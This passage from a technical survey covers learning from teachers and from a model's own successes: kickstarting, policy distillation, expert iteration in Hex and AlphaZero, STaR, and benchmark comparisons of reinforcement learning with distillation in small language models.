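The results depended on how quickly the teacher's influence faded. With one small teacher and a constant λ of 1, the student scored 40.0 after a billion frames and 41.2 after ten billion, barely above its teacher. Reducing λ from 1 to 0 over the first 2 billion frames raised the final score to 60.8. Reducing it from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames gave 50.3, slightly worse than having no teacher. The agents in the table avoided this problem with an automatic method that adjusted λ during training by copying the settings of the most successful agents. For language models, *RELAY* (2026) automatically removes the teacher once the distillation loss stops falling.

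### Skills that reward did not teach

Two laser tag tasks in DMLab-30 show what the specialists contributed. In the task with one opponent, agents met that opponent so rarely that neither a general agent nor a specialist learned to play. A specialist trained against three opponents met them more often, which made exploration easier, and it learned well. The kickstarted student copied that specialist and mastered both tasks, while the automatic method reduced the failed specialist's weight to zero.

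The other task required memory. The agent searches a maze for a goal, then reappears at a random place in the same maze and has to find the goal again. An agent trained on reward from all the tasks never learned to remember the layout, but a specialist did, and so did the student that copied it. The teacher supplied only action probabilities, with no guidance on what to remember, but the student had to retain information from before it was moved to predict those actions. The specialist benefited from remembering a corridor only later, when it returned to the goal, whereas the student got feedback as soon as it failed to predict a turn. This is strong evidence that copying can pass on credit learned over a long delay, because the student didn't have to discover the value of remembering from reward.

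### Who acts, and what the student matches

Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, compared variants of copying in 1,000 grid worlds, each with 400 squares and randomly placed walls and rewards. The student matched the teacher's score in about a third as many training steps when the student chose the actions as when the teacher chose them. This advantage was largest with nearly deterministic teachers, whose play covers little of the grid, and it disappeared as teachers became more random.

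*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) trains students for robot air hockey on 20,000 episodes played by the teacher and 20,000 played by students, with the teacher's actions as targets in both. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studies language models and varies both which model generates the training sequences and the direction of the KL divergence.

The direction of the cross-entropy also matters in the grid worlds. Suppose the teacher goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. If the cross-entropy weights the actions by the teacher's probabilities, the best student also goes left 60% of the time. If it uses the student's probabilities instead, copying the 60–40 split gives a loss of 0.67 and always going left gives only 0.51, so the student learns to always go left. Replacing the cross-entropy with the reverse KL divergence removes this bias, because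 it also rewards the student for varying its choices.

When the student chooses the actions during training, changing its policy also changes the situations it visits, but the usual update treats those situations as fixed. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this update does not follow the gradient of any loss. In small tasks where the student keeps a separate entry for each situation, the update still converges to the teacher's policy, but once reward is added, it can cycle forever. In their example of this cycling, the teacher can distinguish two situations that look the same to the student.

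The remedy is to penalize the student for reaching situations where it will disagree with the teacher. This restores a proper gradient, but the student then has to work out which earlier actions led to the disagreement, which is itself a credit assignment problem. Czarnecki and colleagues did not test how often the original problem occurs in deep networks, but they note that researchers often hide it by lowering the learning rate or stopping early.

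### Flawed teachers

Czarnecki and colleagues tested a teacher that makes mistakes by changing its preferred action in 25% of situations. Students that copied it fully improved at first, then got worse as they learned the mistakes, and ended with 2 to 4 points. Adding reward to the students' training raised this to about 6.5. The best result, about 7, came from copying the teacher only in situations where its expected future reward was higher than the student's. *TADPO* (2026) applies a similar test in off-road driving, where the student learns from a teacher's drive only if the drive earned more reward than the student would expect to earn.

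A teacher can also pass on its estimates of future reward without its actions. Let V(s) be the reward the teacher expects from situation s onwards. The student then receives

r + V(s′) − V(s)

for moving from s to s′, where r is the ordinary reward. In Key-to-Door, a good teacher's V rises when the agent picks up the key, so the student is paid at once for an action that would otherwise pay off a hundred steps later. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except for a constant, which means that the best policy stays the same even if the teacher's estimates are wrong.

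Czarnecki and colleagues tried this in a short corridor with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. When the teacher was perfect, a student that used its values learned faster than one with no teacher, but much more slowly than one that copied the teacher's actions, because it still had to try the actions itself. When the teacher always walked towards the penalty, the student that copied its actions failed, but the student that used its values still learned.

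*Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) separates the two kinds of learning differently. Its teacher learns to drive with frequent rewards. The student then drives with only rare rewards, while learning to match the teacher's internal representations on those drives.

### Reusing earlier agents

Researchers usually train a new agent from scratch when they change its design. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) proposed starting from the previous agent's behaviour instead. The teacher was a DQN agent trained on 400 million frames of each of ten Atari games. The student trained on 10 million frames and lost access to the teacher after the first 6 million.

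On a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1, a student trained without a teacher scored 0.39. Mixing the teacher's recorded play into the student's memory barely helped, unlike the human demonstrations used by Gulcehre and colleagues. This may be because most of these Atari games give frequent rewards, which a student can find without help. Letting the teacher play the start of each episode did not help either. It put the student in situations it might never have reached by itself, and the student did not learn to correct the mistakes it made on the way.

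Kickstarting and DQfD worked better at first, but their performance dropped when the teacher's influence faded. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that imitation had distorted the students' action values, so the values no longer agreed with the rewards. The drop was severe when the students updated each value from the next step alone, but they recovered quickly when each update used the next three steps.

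The paper's own method, QDagger, first trains the student on a million recorded steps of the teacher's play, using both imitation and the value error. It then trains the student on its own play with the same two terms, gradually reducing the weight on imitation. QDagger was the only method to overtake the teacher within 10 million frames, one fortieth of the teacher's training. In a separate test with a more advanced student, imitation alone only matched the teacher. The student improved somewhat and then stopped when the imitation term stayed at full strength, but it kept improving when the term faded.

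Copying from a teacher also shortened training in a simulator of high-altitude balloons, which steer by rising or sinking into different winds. The teacher had trained at large scale for 40 days. In 10 to 12 hours, one student matched it and another surpassed it, while the same network designs failed to reach its level when trained from scratch. Training the teacher further worked even better, but this keeps the old network design. On a simulated running humanoid, the student with a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, but it ended at about the same performance as a student without one.

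### Forgetting the later stages

Wołczyk and colleagues found the same loss of later skills as in *Minecraft* when they trained a simulated robot arm to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. The agent could already do the last two tasks. While it learned the first two from reward, the updates also changed its behaviour in the last two, which it was not practising, and it ended up no better than an agent trained from scratch. Rehearsing recorded examples of the last two tasks during training prevented this, and the agent completed all four in 80% of attempts.

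The same problem explains why ordinary reinforcement learning made the *NetHack* clone worse. The clone practised little beyond the first level, and its score fell to 647, below the 776 of an agent trained without copying. Rehearsing the original bot's games brought the score to 7,610, still below the score with kickstarting. When the researchers started the agents from saved games on the fourth level, rehearsal and kickstarting both did consistently better than ordinary training. The bot's long-term strategy came from rules written by its programmers, so in this case the credit that copying preserved had not been learned from reward.

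Kickstarting preserved the ability to solve Sokoban, a block-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, less well. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps much later. The teacher corrects the student only in situations the student reaches, and early in training the student never reached the puzzle. Rehearsal preserved the skill better because the bot's recorded games included the puzzle.

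Kickstarting failed completely on the robot tasks and in a similar test on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the teacher had learned only the later rooms. In both cases, the student copied the teacher even in the early stages, which the teacher had not been trained on.

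## Experiments on copying one's own successes: expert iteration and self-taught reasoning

A learner without a teacher can produce its own examples by searching for a better move than it would normally choose, or by attempting a problem several times and keeping the attempts that worked. Expert iteration alternates between producing such examples and imitating them, so the examples improve as the learner does.

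### A slow search and a fast network

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration with the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a nine-by-nine grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The expert is a tree search that simulates 10,000 games before each move. The apprentice is a neural network that selects a move immediately from the board position.

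In each simulated game, the search follows the move a in position s with the highest value of

r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s, a))

where n(s) is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n(s, a) is the number that then took the move, r(s, a) is their total reward and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have often won, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, random moves finish the game, and the result updates the counts for every earlier move in the simulation. The search finally plays the move it has tried most.

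The search therefore handles both exploration and credit assignment one position at a time, by comparing a move with the alternatives in the same position. A single result at the end of a full game doesn't provide that comparison.

The apprentice learns to match the share of simulations that each move received, by minimising

L = −Σₐ [n(s, a)/n(s)] log π(a | s)

Anthony and colleagues also trained a network to predict only the search's final choice. Both networks predicted that choice wrongly about 47% of the time, but the one trained on each move's share of the simulations was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its simulations between them, so that network's loss barely penalises it for confusing them. After further training with DAgger, in which the search chose moves for positions the apprentice had reached, the apprentice won 87 of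 162 games against the search it had copied.

Anthony and colleagues next improved the expert by adding a bonus to its search formula for moves to which the network gave a high probability. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original, whereas doubling the original's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. A new apprentice then imitates the stronger search, and the cycle repeats. Without the improvement to the expert, online expert iteration would be the same as DAgger.

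Expert iteration produced stronger players faster than REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, when both started from the same network, and its results varied little over five runs. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a version of MoHex, which had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. It won 75% of games when both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59% when MoHex ran ten times as many.

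The apprentice's progress depends on the quality of the search. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) trained Hex networks with three searches as the expert. The weakest search used a fixed policy for its simulated games, while the other two adjusted their simulations toward moves that had worked. The stronger searches produced stronger networks, and the gaps grew during training because each network also guided the next search.

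### AlphaZero

The best-known example of expert iteration is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network outputs a probability p(a) for each move and a prediction v of the game's result. Training minimises

L = (z − v)² − Σₐ q(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where q(a) is the probability that the search gave to each move, z is the actual result (1, 0 or −1) and the last term penalises large weights. The middle term is imitation of the search. The first term brings in the outcome, and the search then uses v to judge positions without playing the game to its end. A win can therefore affect the choice of a move made much earlier.

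AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to promising moves. AlphaZero needed no human demonstrator, but Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its practice games.

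### The Self-Taught Reasoner

With a language model, the simplest expert is the model itself after its wrong answers have been removed. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, taught a model to reason in this way. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, and have it write a rationale (its reasoning) and an answer for each training question.
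2. Keep the rationales that lead to correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer and ask for a rationale that leads to it. If the new rationale reaches that answer, keep it but remove the hint. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalisation.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the rationales kept.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops improving.

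They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and on school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

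On CommonsenseQA, the result was close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that had been fine-tuned on answers alone.

Rationalisation is meant to let the model learn from problems it never solves on its own, which would otherwise contribute nothing to training. It worked well for addition. GPT-J initially added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and one round of training raised this to 32%. Without rationalisation, the model generally learned to add numbers of one length only after it had mastered numbers one digit shorter. On GSM8K, however, rationalisation supplied examples for only 0.5% of the training questions and made little difference, perhaps because knowing the answer to a word problem does not necessarily reveal the steps.

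Zelikman and colleagues state two limits. First, the model must start above chance, and the older GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic. Outcome learning in general has the same coverage requirement. Second, the method has trouble with questions that are easy to guess, because poor rationales often lead to correct answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five choices per question, it answers 36% correctly, and 56% of the rationales it keeps are sound. With two choices, it answers 60% correctly, but only a third of the rationales it keeps are sound.

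### Filtering as a policy gradient

Training on filtered samples is closely related to reinforcement learning. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x, and let r(y) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the model's chance of solving the problem,

J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y)

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

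∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

This is an average over the solutions that the model writes, which n sampled solutions can estimate:

∇J ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ r(yᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Wrong solutions add nothing to the policy gradient because their reward is 0. For each correct solution, log π(yᵢ | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which supervised fine-tuning increases. The first step of fine-tuning on the correct samples therefore goes in the same direction as a policy gradient step with a reward of 0 or 1.

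The two diverge after that step, because the samples came from the old model. STaR takes many steps on the same solutions, and it generates them by always choosing the most likely token instead of sampling. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe it as an approximation to a policy gradient.

Filtering out wrong solutions never directly lowers their probability. With unlimited fresh samples this would not matter, because probabilities add up to 1, so making correct solutions more likely makes wrong ones less likely. Giving wrong solutions a reward of −1 instead of 0 would then only double the average gradient. In practice, training uses only a few attempts at each problem, often repeatedly, so leaving out the wrong ones can affect the result.

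### One correct solution out of four

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once. Filtering gives the correct attempt a weight of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives the correct attempt a weight of 0.75 and the others −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards, which is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.

| Method | Weight of correct attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
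|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 0 |
| Subtracting the average | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

All three methods give every token of an attempt the same weight, so a detour in a correct solution counts as much as the equation that solved the problem.

Useful steps stand out only when the model has made many attempts. If fine-tuning reproduces the correct solutions perfectly, the new probability of a step is its frequency among them, or by Bayes' rule

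P_new(step) = P(step) × P(success | step) / P(success)

Suppose the model succeeds in 25% of all attempts, but in 75% of those that begin by writing an equation. If it begins this way in 20% of its attempts, one round of training raises that share to 0.20 × 0.75/0.25 = 60%. If it restates the question in 40% of its attempts and this doesn't affect success, that share stays at 40%.

Copying one's own successes still assigns credit based on the outcome, spreading it evenly over the trace as the simplest form of reinforcement learning does. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) aims for finer credit by giving each token of the model's own solutions a separate weight that depends on the correct answer.

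### Early results with larger models

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar procedure, ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on these. They left out rationalisation because, in early tests, it produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

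ReST-EM raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark by about 6 percentage points for both the small and the large model. The large model reached 41.9% after three rounds, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%. Repetition helped because the improved model could produce better examples. But on programming problems, a second round lowered test accuracy even as training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the training set, which had only 2,342 problems.

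Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones, even when Singh and colleagues used the same 5,000 or so questions and one solution to each, perhaps because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write. But the small model did better when trained on the large model's solutions than on its own. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the large model having solved more of the training questions, so the large model probably helped with exploration in this comparison.

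A few months later, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in a solution, so it can give different credit to different tokens. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and included SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems.

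| Benchmark and starting point | Model | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on its solutions | 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| | 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no such fine-tuning | 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| | 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no such fine-tuning | 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| | 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% |

Expert iteration performed best except on GSM8K without fine-tuning, where PPO was slightly ahead. PPO assigns credit more finely, but this gave it no clear advantage. Extra rewards for steps that matched a reference solution gave no clear advantage either, and they slightly lowered PPO's accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning.

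Havrilla and colleagues conclude that limited exploration held both methods back. Halfway through its ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model already solved 76% of GSM8K problems in at least one of 96 attempts, and expert iteration raised this only to 80%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding a correct solution more reliably. But GSM8K problems take only two to eight calculation steps, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare when credit is hard to assign.

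### Rejection sampling against GRPO

Later comparisons used stronger models and GRPO. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO and a round of rejection sampling, which means keeping only the correct attempts. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) explains that GRPO avoids the second network PPO needs by taking its baseline from the other attempts at the same problem.

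Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampled four solutions per problem and compared several ways of training a model on them. RAFT trains the current model on the correct solutions. RAFT++ also corrects for how much the model has changed since it generated them, and caps this correction. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from wrong attempts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
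|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Copying only successes came within a percentage point of GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen sharply. Xiong and colleagues infer that training on wrong attempts helps keep the model exploring. A further result supports this: loosening the cap on increases in a token's probability kept the Llama model's entropy steadier, and RAFT++ then did better late in training.

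Training on wrong attempts can also do harm. Plain REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for wrong answers scored only 24.2% on the Llama model, less than RAFT. Its training reward rose most when Xiong and colleagues discarded problems on which all four attempts had failed. Training on such a problem makes four solutions less likely without giving the model a correct one to imitate. GRPO ignores these problems because every reward equals the average, and Xiong and colleagues consider this its main advantage over REINFORCE. But one of their results fits poorly with this explanation. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation also gives these problems zero weight, yet it did not improve REINFORCE.

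### What the discarded failures could teach

Models can also learn from wrong attempts when their answers are likely to be wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that training only on successes makes models overconfident. They asked each model whether its answer was correct, took the probability of "yes" as its confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

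The evidence for this drawback is mixed. STaR raised the accuracy of Qwen-3-4B on MATH from 40.7% to 43.2% and widened its confidence gap from 0.09 to 0.27. In the other five models the gap changed by at most about 0.02, and in three of them it shrank slightly.

EpiCaR, Yeom and colleagues' method, still trains the model to copy only the correct solutions, but also trains it to label all its attempts as correct or incorrect. EpiCaR produced a smaller gap than STaR in four of the six models, including 0.14 instead of 0.27 in Qwen-3-4B, and higher accuracy in five. The gap was larger than with STaR in the smallest model of each family, and Yeom and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability to benefit.

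### Teaching a language model from game searches

The comparisons in a game search assign credit in more detail than a correct final answer does. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues turned such comparisons into training text for language models in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). They trained search programs on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They wrote out the programs' decisions in words, giving the chosen move, an alternative, a possible reply and the consequences, and checked each sequence by replaying it.

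One group of models learned to reproduce this text. In a second group, each model wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy of that model, which could see the search record, supplied target probabilities for each token. A control group used the second procedure with moves from a simple rule-based program that did no search. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Win rate in unfamiliar games |
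|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 15% |
| Reproducing the search text | 30.3% | 20% |
| Own answers, guided by rule-based moves | 33.9% | 35% |
| Own answers, guided by search | 36.6% | 45% |

The search records helped, but most of the improvement in mathematics also appeared without them. Guidance from the rule-based program accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 percentage points of improvement. Some of the gain may come from the base model learning to give complete answers in the required format.

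Stronger starting models gained less. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B gained 3.1 points in mathematics from search guidance, only 0.4 more than from the rule-based program. With the mode on, it gained almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve in mathematics with search guidance, and its win rate was the same with either program. In reasoning mode, reproducing the search text cut Qwen3-8B's share of legal moves in unfamiliar games from 100% to 31% and its win rate from 54% to 16%.

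## Head-to-head trials of distilled traces and reinforcement learning in small language models

A small language model can learn to reason by practising on problems with an outcome reward, or by imitating the traces of a stronger model. Several teams have trained the same starting model both ways, but they disagree about which method works better, partly because they used very different teachers, numbers of traces and test problems.

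### DeepSeek's comparison

The best-known trial is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and science problems for over 10,000 steps using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. It separately fine-tuned the same base model on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

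| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

On AIME 2024, the distilled model came within about 7 points of R1's score of 79.8%. The model trained with reinforcement learning made about 5 million attempts during training, 512 per step, and ended up level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model of the same size.

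Qwen2.5's training data may have included other models' reasoning traces, which would make DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on it look more effective than it was. DeepSeek therefore repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. Reward alone could therefore teach a small model to reason. DeepSeek did not distil R1 into this base model, but a distilled model of the same size, built on the later Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 55.5% on AIME 2024.

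DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning with small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed to improve AIME scores. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning. The distilled 7B model does benefit from long traces, which suggests that copying can help a small model use long reasoning, though the starting models may have differed in other ways.

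### Mistral's narrower gap

In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral disputed DeepSeek's conclusion. The teacher model, Magistral Medium, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without traces from any other reasoning model, and scored 73.6% on AIME 2024. The student was Mistral Small 3, which has 24 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on traces | Both in sequence |
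|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025, majority vote of 64 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| MATH-500 | 95.4% | 93.2% | 95.9% |
| GPQA | 68.8% | 63.4% | 68.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 46.4% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 42.4% | 44.6% | 47.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 6.1% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

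The average over all nine rows is 60.71 for fine-tuning and 58.91 for reinforcement learning. Most of that difference comes from the two majority votes, where a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Without them, the averages are nearly equal, at 54.2 and 53.8. In DeepSeek's trial, the averages without majority votes are 71.55 for fine-tuning and 58.45 for reinforcement learning.

Mistral's gap is narrower mainly because its reinforcement learning worked better. On AIME 2024, its 24B model scored 19 points higher than DeepSeek's 32B model after reinforcement learning alone, while its distilled model scored 7 points lower than DeepSeek's. Both the starting models and the choice of problems differed. Mistral first trained a model by reinforcement learning, used it to grade the difficulty of every problem, and removed those it solved too easily or never solved. Removing them kept the pass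 rate in the range where a pass-or-fail reward is informative. After all the filtering, 38,000 of about 700,000 mathematics problems remained.

Reinforcement learning after distillation gave the highest single-answer accuracy on every benchmark except GPQA, so the student could still learn from reward after copying its teacher. It did not improve majority-vote accuracy, which fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2024.

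### The same questions and a modest teacher

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, controlled the comparison more tightly by training each student on the same questions under both methods. Distillation used one trace per question, and the student trained on each trace once. The teacher was Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, or the 1.5B version for the smallest student. The scores below are averages over GSM8K and two sets of problems from the MATH benchmark.

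| Starting model | Before | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.1% | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 79.3% | 84.7% | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 64.7% | 36.6% | |
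| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning outperformed training on distilled traces in seven of the eight models, usually by 1 to 5 points. Using both methods in sequence worked best in all five models where Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to try it. This improved on reinforcement learning alone by 6 to 7 points in the Llama and Gemma models but by only about a point in the Qwen models, which is too small a gain to mean much without repeated runs.

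The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, has an unusual habit of writing a Python program in the middle of its answer and then making up the output, since it cannot run the program. Most of its correct answers came from this method, so outcome reward reinforced it. The teacher's traces contained no programs, so distillation removed the habit. Outcome reward can only reinforce methods a model already tries, whereas demonstrations can replace them with a better one.

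### Accuracy and the range of problems a model can solve

Javaheri and colleagues also sampled 256 answers per question from three of the models. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at high k. This fits an earlier finding in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

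| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same thing happened with several model families, in programming and in problems with images. On AIME 2024, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once in many attempts. The base model solved the same 19 and four more. For most of the hardest problems that the base model solved, Yue and colleagues found at least one answer with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. By contrast, a distilled model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on R1's traces, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

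Part of the explanation may lie in the two directions of KL divergence. Imagine a nearly perfect teacher that gives each answer y the probability

p*(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is a small constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the student's distribution and H(p) its entropy, the reverse KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ p*) = −(1/β) [E r + β H(p)] + log Z

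Z does not depend on the student, so minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the expected reward plus a small entropy bonus, which rewards variety. Reinforcement learning with this bonus therefore imitates a perfect teacher under reverse KL, which lets the student settle on a few correct solutions. Distillation uses forward KL, under which the student spreads its probability more widely, so it makes more mistakes on a single attempt but covers more of the rare solutions. Javaheri and colleagues speculate that this explains the difference in pass@k.

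### Why hard problems stay hard

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, point to a simpler cause. GRPO typically makes about eight attempts per question. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases, and the question contributes nothing to the update. Easier questions determine how the model changes, which also affects its answers to the hard ones. Better credit assignment within a successful attempt would not fix this failure of exploration.

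On the 500 test problems of MATH-500, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 60.6% to 74.2% and left pass@256 at about 97%. Nearly all the improvement came from questions the model already solved fairly often.

Kim and colleagues also argue that training sacrifices performance on the hardest questions. After training, the model failed to solve three of the 18 questions that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts. This is weak evidence, because a question with a true success rate of 2 in 256 has a 13% chance of going unsolved in a second set of 256 attempts even if the model hasn't changed. There is clearer evidence that the model didn't improve on these questions than that it got worse.

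Pass@k can also miss improvement in the solutions themselves. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on its own correct solutions, which raised test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct solutions from the version trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost matching that version's 74.8%. The training questions were the same, so the reinforcement-trained model must have been writing solutions that were more useful to learn from. Copying them gave the base model nearly all of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that a student benefits from the credit assignment its teacher has already done.

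### When distillation widens the range

Kim and colleagues then asked whether a student's gain in range comes from the teacher's way of reasoning or from its knowledge. They compared the 1.5B base model with two distilled versions. The first was DeepSeek's, trained on the 800,000 examples from R1. They trained the second themselves on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, using only questions that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, so that the student would learn a way of reasoning but no new knowledge.

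DeepSeek's version reached a pass@256 of 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.7% for the base model. Another 256 attempts did not improve the base model's result. The second version scored 68% on MATH-500, against 60% for the base model, but its advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. It failed to solve seven of the 18 questions that the base model had rarely solved, more than chance would explain. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

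Their experiment does not isolate the effect of knowledge very well. The base model could solve about 97% of the training questions, so leaving out the rest removed only around 200 of 7,500. The two students differed much more in other ways. One had a stronger teacher and 800,000 examples, while the other had at most four traces for each of about 7,300 questions. Any of these differences could account for the wider range. The result does show that copying long reasoning alone does not widen the range.

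### Longer reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues leave open whether more reinforcement learning would change their result. The run in the table above lasted 450 steps, compared with more than 10,000 in DeepSeek's trial. Yue and colleagues also found that using 32 attempts per question instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k, as expected if too few successes limit learning on hard questions.

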